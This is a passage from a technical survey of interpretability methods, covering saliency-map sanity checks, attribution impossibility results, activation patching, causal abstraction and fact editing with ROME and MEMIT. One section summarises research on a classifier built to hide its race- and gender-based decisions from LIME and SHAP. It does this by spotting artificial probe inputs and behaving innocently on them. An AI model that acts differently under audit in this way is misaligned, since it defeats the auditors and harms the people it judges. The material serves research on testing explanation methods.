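| Integrated gradients | Average gradient from a baseline, multiplied by the change in the pixel | Signs changed, but outlines remained |
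| Guided Backpropagation | Gradient with negative values dropped at each ReLU | Almost no change |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by Guided Backpropagation | Almost no change |

The outlines in the mixed cases come from the image. If a digit is drawn on a black background, the background pixels are 0, and 0 times any gradient is 0, so the shape of the digit shows up whatever the weights are. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers in Inception v3, a person could still make out the bird from the original photograph in the saliency map. They also found that an edge detector, which uses no model, produces pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps.

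In a second test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of them. The gradient and GradCAM maps changed again. The Guided Backpropagation maps changed too, but they still highlighted parts of the digit that looked like plausible evidence, even though the labels had no real connection to the images.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results of these tests depend on the task as well as the method. The researchers built images with multiple objects, only one of which determined the label, and compared the maps of trained and random networks. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation both passed, because both highlighted the relevant object in the trained network. This suggests that Guided Backpropagation had failed the earlier tests partly because their images usually contained one prominent object, which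 almost any map will trace.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the results also depend on how researchers randomise the weights. It still supports part of the original conclusion, because every method that left the gradients unmodified was sensitive to the randomisation. With integrated gradients on an Inception model, the rank correlation between the maps from before and after randomisation fell close to zero as soon as the last layer was randomised.

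Researchers still use the test. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) proposes a new attribution method and reports that its maps for the image classifier ResNet-18 diverge from the originals as more layers become random. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity for its own maps and concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model really sees. Low similarity is not enough to show this, because a picture that encoded all the weights as meaningless coloured dots would also change completely when the weights did.

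Passing the test shows that a map depends on the parameters in general. The gradient passes for networks A and B because it changes from 2 to −0.2 when random numbers such as 0.3 and −0.5 replace the output weights. But it was 2 for both networks before randomisation, so passing is no evidence that the map can show what an individual weight does. Randomising one layer at a time tests whether the map depends on that layer, but it usually ruins the prediction that the map was supposed to explain.

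### Changing hyperparameters

Randomisation compares a trained network with a broken one, whereas Karimi, Muandet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Explanation and Prediction*, compared many working networks. They used 30,000 small image classifiers that other researchers had trained, each with 4,970 parameters. The classifiers had the same architecture and random seed but different hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the optimiser. For each image, Karimi and colleagues measured how much changing a hyperparameter altered the prediction and the saliency map, then correlated the two effects.

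As a reference, Karimi and colleagues included an "explanation" that was a copy of the prediction, for which the correlation is perfect. For gradients and integrated gradients, the correlation was higher among more accurate models but still far below this reference. They then shuffled the predictions before computing the maps, to estimate how much of the hyperparameters' effect on the maps ran through the prediction. By this measure, the maps fell further short of the reference in the more accurate models, which people are likely to deploy. Most of the effect bypassed the prediction for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of noisy copies of an image, and for GradCAM, which had passed the earlier randomisation test.

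Karimi and colleagues treat the direct effect as undesirable, but a good explanation needs some of it. Suppose one model outputs its first feature and another outputs its second. For the input (1, 1), both predict 1, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The explanations should differ because the models reach the same prediction in different ways. It is therefore questionable whether an explanation should depend only on the prediction. Still, the results show that a saliency map can change a lot for reasons that a user who looks only at the prediction would never notice.

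This study also provides little information about individual parameters. Changing a hyperparameter and retraining can alter every weight, so the measured effect combines the effects of all those changes. Karimi and colleagues caution that they analysed existing models instead of training new ones, and that all the models were small.

### Limits on inferring behaviour near an input

Feature scores can be misleading even about the inputs. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline output. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

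A single feature is enough to show how completeness causes trouble. Completeness requires the feature's score to equal the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline, whatever happens in between. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1. One model outputs x. Another rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls steadily, passing through 1 at x = 1. The feature scores 1 in both models, but raising the feature slightly above 1 increases the first model's output and decreases the second's.

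Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the same thing can happen with any number of features. If the class of models is rich enough, as it is for reasonably large neural networks, then for any behaviour near the input and any score for a feature, it contains a model with both. In the worst case, using the score to decide between two possible behaviours is therefore no better than tossing a coin. The plain gradient doesn't have this problem for sufficiently small changes, because it measures the local slope directly.

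The worst case might be rare, so they also looked at averages. For curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of a complete and linear score disagreed with the direction of the slope for between a quarter and a half of the curves. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and used each method to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

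Their alternative is to ask one specific question and run the model enough times to answer it. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a sensitivity of a certain size more than 90% of the time, without false alarms, assuming a limit on how steeply the output can change. This works well for questions about inputs, but even unlimited runs would not distinguish network A from network B.

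*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking puts every pair of features in order. If two features are nearly identical, one model may rely mainly on the first and an equally accurate model mainly on the second. A faithful ranking has to change from one model to the other, so it isn't stable. The core proof takes four lines, and a computer has checked it in the proof language Lean. These two models compute different functions, unlike A and B, but both results rely on the fact that training doesn't determine a single solution.

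### A classifier built to deceive LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP run the model on artificial inputs, which often look unlike real data. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) used this difference to hide a classifier's discrimination. One part of the classifier detects whether an input looks real or artificial. It sends real-looking inputs to a second part, which decides using only race or gender, and artificial-looking ones to a third, which decides using a harmless feature.

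They tried this on records of 6,172 criminal defendants (COMPAS), crime figures for 1,994 US communities, and 1,000 German loan applications, building separate classifiers to deceive LIME and SHAP. The table shows the percentage of test cases in which the explanation ranked the harmless feature first instead of race or gender, and the percentage in which the deceptive classifier made the same decision as the purely biased one.

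| Dataset | LIME deceived | Same decisions (LIME version) | SHAP deceived | Same decisions (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100 | 100 | 84 | 91 |
| Communities and Crime | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| German Credit | 91 | 100 | 85 | 80 |

The attack on LIME was close to perfect. For one defendant, LIME's coefficient for race went from −0.42 to 0, and an irrelevant feature got a coefficient of the same size instead. The attack on SHAP was weaker than it looks in the fourth column, because in up to a quarter of cases the classifier no longer made the biased decision it was meant to preserve. When the harmless part used two features, the attack misled SHAP in only 67% of COMPAS cases and 71% of communities. Slack and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that SHAP's scores add up to the prediction, which tends to spread them over several features.

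The attack also needs a good detector. On COMPAS, LIME became very vulnerable once the detector's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that goes up to 1, passed 0.8. The attack began to affect SHAP's explanations at about 0.45, but removing all sign of the bias from them took a very accurate detector. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against this attack.

LIME's explanation was accurate for the artificial inputs, on which the classifier ignored race, but it was wrong for real defendants. This is the same problem as with comparison values, with an input in place of a weight. The experiment also shows that an explanation can depend on parameters that have no effect on the predictions it is meant to explain. In the LIME version, real defendants went to the biased part, so deleting the harmless part would have left their predictions unchanged. Yet the harmless part determined the explanation, so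 randomising it would have changed LIME's scores and made LIME look properly sensitive to the model's parameters.

### What feature scores are good for

Feature scores are still useful, since many people only need to know what a model responds to. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed its predictions on ten other photographs to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations, which highlighted patches of snow, only three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

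In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues used a classifier that distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from those about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanations included words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them about atheism. The classifier scored only 57.3% on websites about the two subjects. A version trained after researchers removed many such words scored lower on the newsgroup posts (88.6%) but higher on the websites (69.0%). Most people without training in machine learning picked this better classifier when they saw explanations from both, even though the other had higher test accuracy.

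Ribeiro and colleagues also tested directly whether LIME finds the features a model uses. On simple models that used at most ten features for any input, it recovered more than 90% of those features on average. This doesn't guarantee similar results for a large neural network. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) review repeated findings that importance scores misrepresent models and that their accuracy depends on both the task and the model. They suggest that post-hoc explanations suit situations where people can verify the result independently, such as drug discovery, where a laboratory experiment can test the hypothesis a score suggests. For a photograph of a husky, the equivalent test is to replace the snow with grass and run the classifier again.

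That check would confirm that the classifier responds to snow, but it would not show which parameters are responsible. Ribeiro and colleagues knew part of the answer from how they had built the classifier. They took image features from an early layer of an Inception network that someone else had trained, and fitted only a logistic regression, with one weight per feature, to their own photographs. The rule linking snow to wolves must therefore have been in the regression's weights, but the highlighted patches do not show this.

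## Interventions on activations

Feature scores relate a prediction to its input but leave out the steps in between. To study those steps, researchers replace some of a trained network's activations while it runs. The parameters don't change, so any change in the output comes from the replaced values.

### Activation patching

The most common of these experiments is activation patching. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, explain it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experiment takes three runs:

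1. In the clean run, the model receives the Eiffel Tower prompt, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the altered run, the model receives the Colosseum prompt, and the researcher records its output.
3. In the patched run, the model receives the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces one component's activation with the saved value from the clean run.

If the patched run produces "Paris" instead of "Rome", the replaced activation is enough to switch the answer. Usually the switch is only partial, so researchers measure it. A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. Let D be the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". The share of the behaviour restored is

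(D in the patched run − D in the altered run) / (D in the clean run − D in the altered run).

Suppose D is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the altered run and 2 in the patched run. The patch has restored 6 of the 8 units that D lost in the altered run, or 75%. Researchers repeat the patched run for every component they want to test.

Patching can only reveal components whose activations differ between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these finds components that deal with the person, but misses any that determine that the answer should be a country, because they do the same thing in both runs. The parameters of those components may be essential to the answer "Germany" and still get a score of zero. Patching between the Colosseum prompt and its Italian translation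 instead finds components that handle language, and replacing "in the city of" with "in the country of" finds those that select which fact to recall.

Activation patching is a form of causal mediation analysis, which measures how much of a cause's effect runs through an intermediate variable, the mediator. Here the cause is the change of prompt, the mediator is the component's activation, and the outcome is D. In the example, the total effect is 8 and the indirect effect is 6. The indirect effect is the change in D when the prompt stays the same and only the mediator takes its clean value. To measure the direct effect, a researcher would switch to the clean prompt while holding the mediator at its altered value.

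As with the AND and OR gates discussed earlier, the direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total effect. If the answer requires both the mediator and another route through the network, both effects are 0, and if either route is enough, both are 8. A restored share of 75% therefore doesn't mean that other components account for the remaining 25%.

A variant called path patching lets the replaced activation reach only one later component. Researchers can use it to tell whether a component affects the output only through a second component or also directly.

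### Testing a whole algorithm

A list of important components does not explain what they compute. Causal abstraction starts with a proposed algorithm and tests whether interventions on the network have the effects that the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) uses a task with four items, a, b, c and d. The answer is "yes" if the statements "a equals b" and "c equals d" are both true or both false. One possible algorithm checks each statement separately and then compares the results.

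Suppose a researcher thinks that certain activations represent whether a equals b. In one input, a equals b but c and d differ, so the answer is "no". In a second input, a and b differ. The researcher runs the first input but replaces the chosen activations with those from the second. Under the algorithm, "a equals b" and "c equals d" now both count as false, so the answer should become "yes". The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network gives the predicted answer.

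The relevant information may be spread over many neurons, so a method called distributed alignment search learns an alignment map, which converts the activations into new coordinates and back. It trains the map so that swapping certain coordinates has the effects the algorithm predicts. Each variable in the algorithm must have its own separate set of coordinates.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, instead tests whether replacements that shouldn't change a network's output do change it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* describes an imaginary network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head, which moves information between positions in a text, copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron then responds to the combination and raises the score for "Prize". If this account is right, the head's output could come from any other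 prompt that starts with "Nobel", and the neuron's other input could come from any prompt that ends in "Peace". Everything else in the network could come from random words. A researcher makes all these replacements at once and checks whether the network still outputs "Prize". If it doesn't, the account is incomplete.

### Replacement values and metrics

As with ablations of parameters, the results of interventions on activations depend on the replacement value. Zhang and Nanda compared swapping the landmark in a prompt for another one with adding random noise to the numbers that represent its name. In GPT-2 XL, tested on 145 pairs of factual prompts, noise gave a clear peak in importance around layer 16, but the peak was hardly visible with swapped names. Across their tests on this model, the highest effect was two to five times as large with noise as with swapped names.

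Zhang and Nanda then tested both methods on GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Researchers had already found a circuit for this task by hand. Swaps and noise picked out different attention heads from that circuit, and neither method came close to finding all of it. With noise, one head that normally helps by detecting a repeated name appeared to harm performance. Zhang and Nanda found that this head's usual attention pattern largely disappeared under noise. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never reaches on normal text, and they recommend swaps.

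*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proposes a stricter test than replacing the activations outside a circuit with a single value, such as zero or an average. The test verifies that the circuit's output changes by no more than a chosen tolerance, whatever values those activations take as the input varies within a set range. If a circuit passes, the result can't be an artifact of the replacement value chosen, though this holds only for inputs within that range.

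The choice of metric also affects which components seem important. If there are only two possible answers, raising D by 2 moves the probability of "Paris" from 0.2% to 1.8% when D starts at −6, but from 27% to 73% when it starts at −1. A researcher who measures probabilities would therefore think a component that adds 2 to D is unimportant in the first case and decisive in the second. Both guides to patching recommend the logit difference for this reason.

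But the logit difference can be misleading too. In the example with values of 4 and −4, a patch that broke the model and gave both cities the same score would bring D to 0, which is 50% restoration by the formula. Checking the two logits separately would reveal the problem. Some components also push against the correct answer, so a circuit that omits them can match the full model's performance even if it contains only half of the helpful components.

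### Compensation after an ablation

When researchers ablate a component, later layers sometimes partly compensate for the loss. In GPT-2 small, some heads copy the correct name to the output. If researchers ablate one of these heads, a backup head that normally contributes little starts to copy the name instead. McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect in 2023. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching*, they found that the backup replaced about 70% of the lost contribution.

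Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference, and a backup head adds 1.4 once the first head is ablated. The ablation then lowers the logit difference by only 0.6. Both figures are correct. The 2 measures what the head contributed in the normal run, and the 0.6 measures the net effect of removing it. The net effect also depends on the backup head's parameters, even though these did little to produce the original prediction. This is preemption, as in the earlier discussion of backup causes, and it makes the active cause look weaker than it was.

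### How many components to keep

Programs that search for circuits usually keep a limited number of candidate components, and researchers often set this limit by convention. In *Causal Syntax Circuits in CodeLMs*, Kumar, Maity and colleagues (2026) tested how much the limit matters. They asked whether a small group of components produces code models' tendency to write Python when nobody specifies a language.

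The main prompts came in pairs, one in Python and one in Rust, C# or PHP, and each ended where the next token had to be specific to one language. The score was the probability of tokens typical of the other language minus the probability of tokens typical of Python. The two prompts in a pair differed in score by about 1.6 on average, out of a possible 2.

To find a circuit, Kumar and colleagues replaced each component's activation with its average and ranked the components by how much damage this did. They kept the top 12 or the top 40 as candidates. They then built a smaller set from these candidates, adding one component at a time until patching the set into the Python run had 90% of the effect of patching all the candidates. They compared the resulting circuit with 30 random sets of the same size and corrected for the number of comparisons.

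| Prompts | Models | Candidates kept | Circuits that beat random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed pairs | Base | 12 | 1 of 15 |
| Constructed pairs | Base | 40 | 6 of 15 |
| Constructed pairs | Instruction-tuned | 12 | 2 of 15 |
| Existing programs | Base | 12 | 0 of 10 |

A researcher using a budget of 12 would probably conclude that the preference for Python has no compact circuit, but with a budget of 40 might conclude that it often has one. Only one combination of model and language passed at both budgets.

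A circuit's effect can also be statistically reliable when compared with random sets but far too small to explain the behaviour. Of the six circuits that passed with 40 candidates, four restored only about 1% to 4% of the difference between the two prompts, and the other two restored roughly 40% and 70%. Because a search selects its circuit for having a large effect, the circuit has an advantage over random sets unless the comparison uses new prompts.

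The last row of the table reflects the prompts more than the models. On existing programs, the next token at the tested position rarely revealed the language, so the difference in score between paired prompts fell from about 1.6 to about 0.01, and a patch had almost nothing to restore.

Some patches had the opposite of the intended effect. In CodeLlama-7B, copying activations from a C# prompt made the model favour Python more strongly. Whenever a patch backfired in this way, the search had failed to find a compact set and returned all its candidates. Kumar and colleagues attribute the CodeLlama result to late activations computed in the middle of a C# function, which don't fit a prompt that has just specified Python. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists such mismatches between an activation and its new context among the general limits of patching.

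### An illusion in patched directions

Instead of replacing a component's whole activation, researchers can replace only the part that lies along one direction. If v is a direction of length 1, and p is how far an activation extends along v, then patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

new activation = activation on B + (p on A − p on B) × v.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the answer through a route that the model wasn't using. Suppose a component has two neurons, with activations (2, 0) on the Eiffel Tower prompt and (0, 0) on the Colosseum prompt. Later layers read only the second neuron, which is 0 in both runs, so this component doesn't help the model distinguish the prompts. Patching the whole activation confirms this, because the second neuron stays at 0 and the answer doesn't change.

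Patching along the diagonal direction, which weights both neurons equally, changes the activation to (1, 1). The later layers then receive 1, and the output can change. The diagonal combines a direction whose value differs between the prompts but has no effect on the output with a dormant direction whose value is the same for both prompts but could affect the output. A search for directions with large effects, such as distributed alignment search, can easily find such combinations.

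Makelov and colleagues found a real case in a task where the model completes sentences with the right name. A single direction in one feed-forward layer appeared to carry information about the position of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing. They expect such directions to be common in feed-forward layers between two communicating components. They also found a direction elsewhere in the model that passed further tests of its role, so they do not object to patching directions in general.

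Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their searches.

The disagreement is partly about how to describe the same arithmetic. The activation (2, 0) is the sum of (1, 1) and (1, −1), which would push the second neuron's value in opposite directions. One can call the second neuron unused, or say that two signals pass through it and cancel. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this alternative but consider it implausible for so many layers. The description hardly matters to someone who only wants to control the model, because the patch works. But under either description, the patch is poor evidence of why the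 model produced "Paris", since the component had no net effect on the original answer.

### Several explanations can pass

Even a flawless test may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. In that network, they found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent interpretations as a sequence of logic gates.

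They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. Interchange interventions gave perfect scores for 159 such matches, some for each algorithm, so the network could be interpreted as implementing either one.

Some of the 85 circuits presumably differ only in connections that don't matter, which would make the count less alarming. But the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers went from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though only up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues concede that large language models may behave differently, but they argue that someone would have to show why. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that they do, because searches on different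 subsets of inputs from the same task produced circuits with different structures that worked interchangeably.

Sutter and colleagues proved a more sweeping result about alignment maps. If a map can be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm that solves a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be counted, as is true of texts.
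- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
- Each layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

Since the activations identify the input, a sufficiently powerful map can compute the algorithm's variables and store them in the new coordinates. After a swap, the map can convert the result into whatever activation leads to the predicted output. The map is then carrying out the algorithm, using input information that the network has merely preserved.

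In experiments, this happened even without the last assumption. Sutter and colleagues took Pythia language models with random, untrained parameters and tested whether they implemented an algorithm for completing sentences with the right name. With complicated maps, the interchange intervention accuracy was 100%, although the models couldn't do the task.

Restricting the map to linear functions removes this problem. On the largest of these models, linear maps came close to perfect alignment only after training. But it requires assuming that the model represents information linearly, and there is growing evidence that some information isn't represented that way. The map's complexity could be limited instead, but nobody has a principled way to set the limit. Whichever maps are allowed, running the same test on an untrained network is a sensible control.

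A linear map doesn't guarantee a unique answer either. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, preferring the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation. A stricter standard would require an explanation to account for all of the network's states and justify every component it leaves out. Their more relaxed alternative is to accept several explanations if each predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. That may be enough for engineering, but two circuits that meet this standard can attribute the same prediction to different parameters.

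### An audit of causal claims

Papers that report "the circuit" for a behaviour imply that there is only one. Joshi and colleagues counted such wording among the gaps between claims and methods in their audit of 50 papers. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supports. The rate averaged 64% in the 16 papers that searched for circuits.

Claude Opus 4.5 produced the main set of labels under human oversight. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, then labelled all the claims again from fixed instructions. Joshi and colleagues measured agreement among the seven with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. It was 0.66 for what each method can establish, 0.56 for the strength of the wording and 0.56 for the gap between the two. They had set a threshold of 0.6 in advance, and the labels for wording fell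 below it. The proportion of claims with a gap ranged from 34% to 66% depending on the model. People checked 43 claims against the original papers and corrected 16% of them, mostly for errors about where in the paper the claim appeared.

"About half" is a rough figure. It falls to 47.0% if one excuses phrases that may be conventional, such as calling a circuit someone found "the circuit". The coding also disregarded hedges such as "may encode". Joshi and colleagues warn against citing the figure as evidence that the findings are untrustworthy. The figure measures how readers might misunderstand the wording, and one of the strongly worded papers they used as an example reports results that several groups have replicated.

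### Forecasting the effect of an intervention

A more practical test of an explanation is whether it predicts the effect of a new intervention. Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Memory Localization*, applied this test to steering, which adds a direction to a model's activations to make an answer more or less likely. They built directions for 3,000 questions and answers and measured how steering changed the model's preference between a desired answer and an alternative. They also checked whether steering damaged closely related answers or general knowledge.

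They then tried to predict the effects of steering at strengths of 0.25 and 0.5. One set of predictions used static localisation, meaning measures taken without intervening, such as how well a direction separates activations for the two answers. Another set also used the results of a trial at a strength of 0.1. The table shows how well both sets did for Qwen3-1.7B on 500 of the questions. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means the predictor ranks every case with the effect above every case without it.

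| Effect of stronger steering | Static localisation | With the small trial |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts the target answer | 0.678 | 0.798 |
| Shifts the target answer without damage | 0.670 | 0.783 |
| Damages related answers | 0.568 | 0.840 |
| Damages general knowledge | 0.535 | 0.822 |

Trying a weak push first greatly improved predictions of what a stronger push in the same direction would do, especially the damage it would cause. That isn't surprising, but static localisation measures added little to predictions based on simple facts such as the model's original preference and the layer. Two other small models showed the same pattern.

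The evidence is limited to models with at most about 3 billion parameters and to shifts in preference between two given answers. When the models wrote freely, steering did not reliably turn wrong answers into right ones. Jing and colleagues also found that the measurements transferred only weakly to edits of the model's parameters, so knowing how a model responds to a changed activation may not help much in deciding which parameters to change.

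### Signals created by earlier parameters

More basically, activation patching doesn't identify the parameters behind a prediction because a component's activation can matter by passing on a signal that other parameters created. In the imaginary "Nobel Peace" network, patching the neuron alone restores "Prize" when the rest of the run uses random words. The neuron's saved activation already includes the effect of the attention head, so the patch restores the head's contribution without patching the head itself. In general, a saved activation from a late layer carries the effects of every earlier component that fed into it.

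Suppose a model's knowledge that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris depends on the weights of an early component, which turns the landmark's name into a signal for "Paris". A later component copies any city signal to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. If this is the only route, patching either component's activation into the Colosseum run restores 100% of the behaviour. Patching the numbers that represent the words "Eiffel Tower" at the model's input also restores 100%, even though they contain no information about Paris until the early component's weights act on them. The score is the same at all three points, so it doesn't show which weights supplied the fact.

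The two-weight network has the same problem. If the clean input is 1 and the altered input is 0, patching its activation restores the whole output of 6, whether the weights are 2 and 3 or 3 and 2. All three runs of a patching experiment use the same weights, so the experiment compares only the effects of different inputs. To distinguish the component that holds the fact from the one that copies it, a researcher has to keep the prompt fixed and change the weights. If the later component only copies, replacing its weights with those of a model that never learned about the Eiffel Tower would still give the answer "Paris". Replacing the early component's weights in the same way would remove the answer.

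## Interventions on parameters

In the Eiffel Tower example, researchers can change the weights of the early component, which supplies "Paris", or of the later one, which copies it, in three ways while the prompt stays the same. They can remove weights, usually by setting them to zero. They can edit weights, which means calculating new values that make the model produce a chosen answer. They can also transplant weights from another model with the same architecture. Each design compares the actual weights with different values, so the results differ:

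| Design | Comparison value | Change to the early component | Change to the later component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Zero | "Paris" disappears | "Paris" disappears |
| Editing | Values calculated to give "Rome" | Answer becomes "Rome" | Answer becomes "Rome" |
| Transplant | Values from a model that never learned about the tower | "Paris" disappears | Answer stays "Paris" |

Removal shows that the answer depends on both components, and editing shows that either one can control it. Only the transplant distinguishes them, although the two edits differ in their side effects. For example, an edit that makes the later component turn every "Paris" signal into "Rome" will also make the model place the Louvre in Rome.

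A transplant makes sense only if the two models use their weights in compatible ways. For example, the product networks with weights (2, 3) and (3, 2) compute the same function, but copying a single weight from one to the other changes the output. A model and a further-trained version of it are a safer pair, since the further training starts from the original model's weights.

Setting all of a neuron's outgoing weights to zero has the same effect as setting its activation to zero on every input. Removing whole neurons therefore has the same problems as activation ablation, including backup components that take over. Removal is more precise only when researchers remove part of a component, such as one of a neuron's outgoing weights.

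### Editing a fact

The best-known method for editing facts is ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. They first used causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that adds noise to the subject of a sentence, then restores the original activations a few layers at a time. On average, restoring early to middle feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject had the largest effect. They used this result to choose which layer to edit. The default for GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, is layer 6.

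As Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) explain in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, ROME treats a weight matrix W in that layer as a memory. The activations that enter W at the end of "Eiffel Tower" are a key k, and the output Wk is the value stored under that key. The method searches for a new value v* that makes the model answer "Rome", then changes W so that k produces v*. The simplest such change is

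ΔW = (v* − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀk).

This gives (W + ΔW)k = v* and leaves the output unchanged for any key at right angles to k. For other keys, the output shifts in proportion to their overlap with k. If the tower's key is (1, 0) and the Louvre's is (0.6, 0.8), the Louvre's output shifts 60% as much as the tower's. ROME also uses statistics about other keys to limit these side effects.

v* can be any value that leads to the new answer. The search for it doesn't depend on how the old weights stored the old answer, or whether this layer stored it at all.

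### Whether tracing shows where to edit

Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing a fact predicts where editing it will work. They took 652 facts that GPT-J already predicted correctly and edited each one at nine layers. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, divided by the largest rise possible. At layer 6, success was slightly lower for facts with stronger tracing effects there (correlation −0.13), and at most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

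For ROME, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Tracing had little variation left to explain, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Most of the 94.7% presumably reflects the failures at that layer.

Hase and colleagues repeated the test with four editing methods and five goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer explained less of the variation than before, 58.5% on average, but tracing still added at most 3.2%. So for these models and methods, knowing where tracing locates a fact is almost useless for choosing a layer to edit.

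### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

One reason is that each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, which later layers take as input. Suppose three layers add 0, 4 and 0 to the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". The second layer produces the whole difference. An editor can change the answer from "Paris" to "Rome" by making the third layer add −8, which brings the total to −4. Before the edit, setting the third layer's weights to zero would have changed nothing, so the edit's success shows only that the third layer can override the second layer's contribution.

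Hase and colleagues propose a similar explanation, in which many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. They find this somewhat puzzling because swapping whole layers badly damages a transformer, which suggests it matters where information enters the running total. The two observations are compatible if editing methods calculate a value suited to the layer they change, whereas a swapped layer has weights suited to a different position.

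Another reason tracing predicts editing success poorly is that, like other activation patching, it can pick out layers that only pass on a signal from earlier weights. Tracing also uses a noisy input, while an ordinary edit uses a clean one. It predicted success best when Hase and colleagues trained the model to give the right answer to the noisy input, but even then it explained only about 3% more of the variation.

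Researchers often confirm that they have found the right component by editing it and checking that the behaviour changes. Hase and colleagues point out that this check doesn't show whether edits work better where the localisation is stronger, whether the behaviour could change without this component, or whether another location would work as well. Answering these questions requires making the same edit in many places, and for ROME most of those edits would have worked.

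### Edits to diffusion language models

The disagreement between tracing and editing varies from model to model. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in a row of blanks over several steps instead of generating text from left to right. They edited each model with MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads an edit over several layers. They moved a window of four layers through the model and recorded how often the edited model gave the new answer.

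In LLaDA, the layers with strong tracing effects were also the best ones to edit, with a rank correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits still worked well in later layers where the tracing effects had faded. Two other localisation methods, one using gradients and one removing the outputs of feed-forward layers, agreed with tracing in both models, with correlations of at least 0.90, so unreliable tracing doesn't explain the difference.

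The 0.98 correlation is compatible with the result from Hase and colleagues because they asked whether tracing an individual fact predicts success in editing that fact, whereas Park and Jo compared averages over many facts, layer by layer. Tracing can identify a generally good region for edits without showing which facts are easy to edit there. Neighbouring windows also overlap, so two curves that both fall towards the later layers will easily be highly correlated. Park and Jo chose the layers for their main experiments by trying edits directly rather than by tracing.

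They also found that an edit can fail even when it targets the right layers. When the new answer was four tokens long, only 27% of edits to LLaDA succeeded. The method had calculated each edit with all four tokens blank, although the model fills them in one at a time. With the same layers edited, more optimisation steps raised the rate to 39%, and including partly filled answers in those steps raised it to 73%. The failure of an edit, like its success, is therefore weak evidence about where a fact is stored.

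### Removing and adding signals within a model

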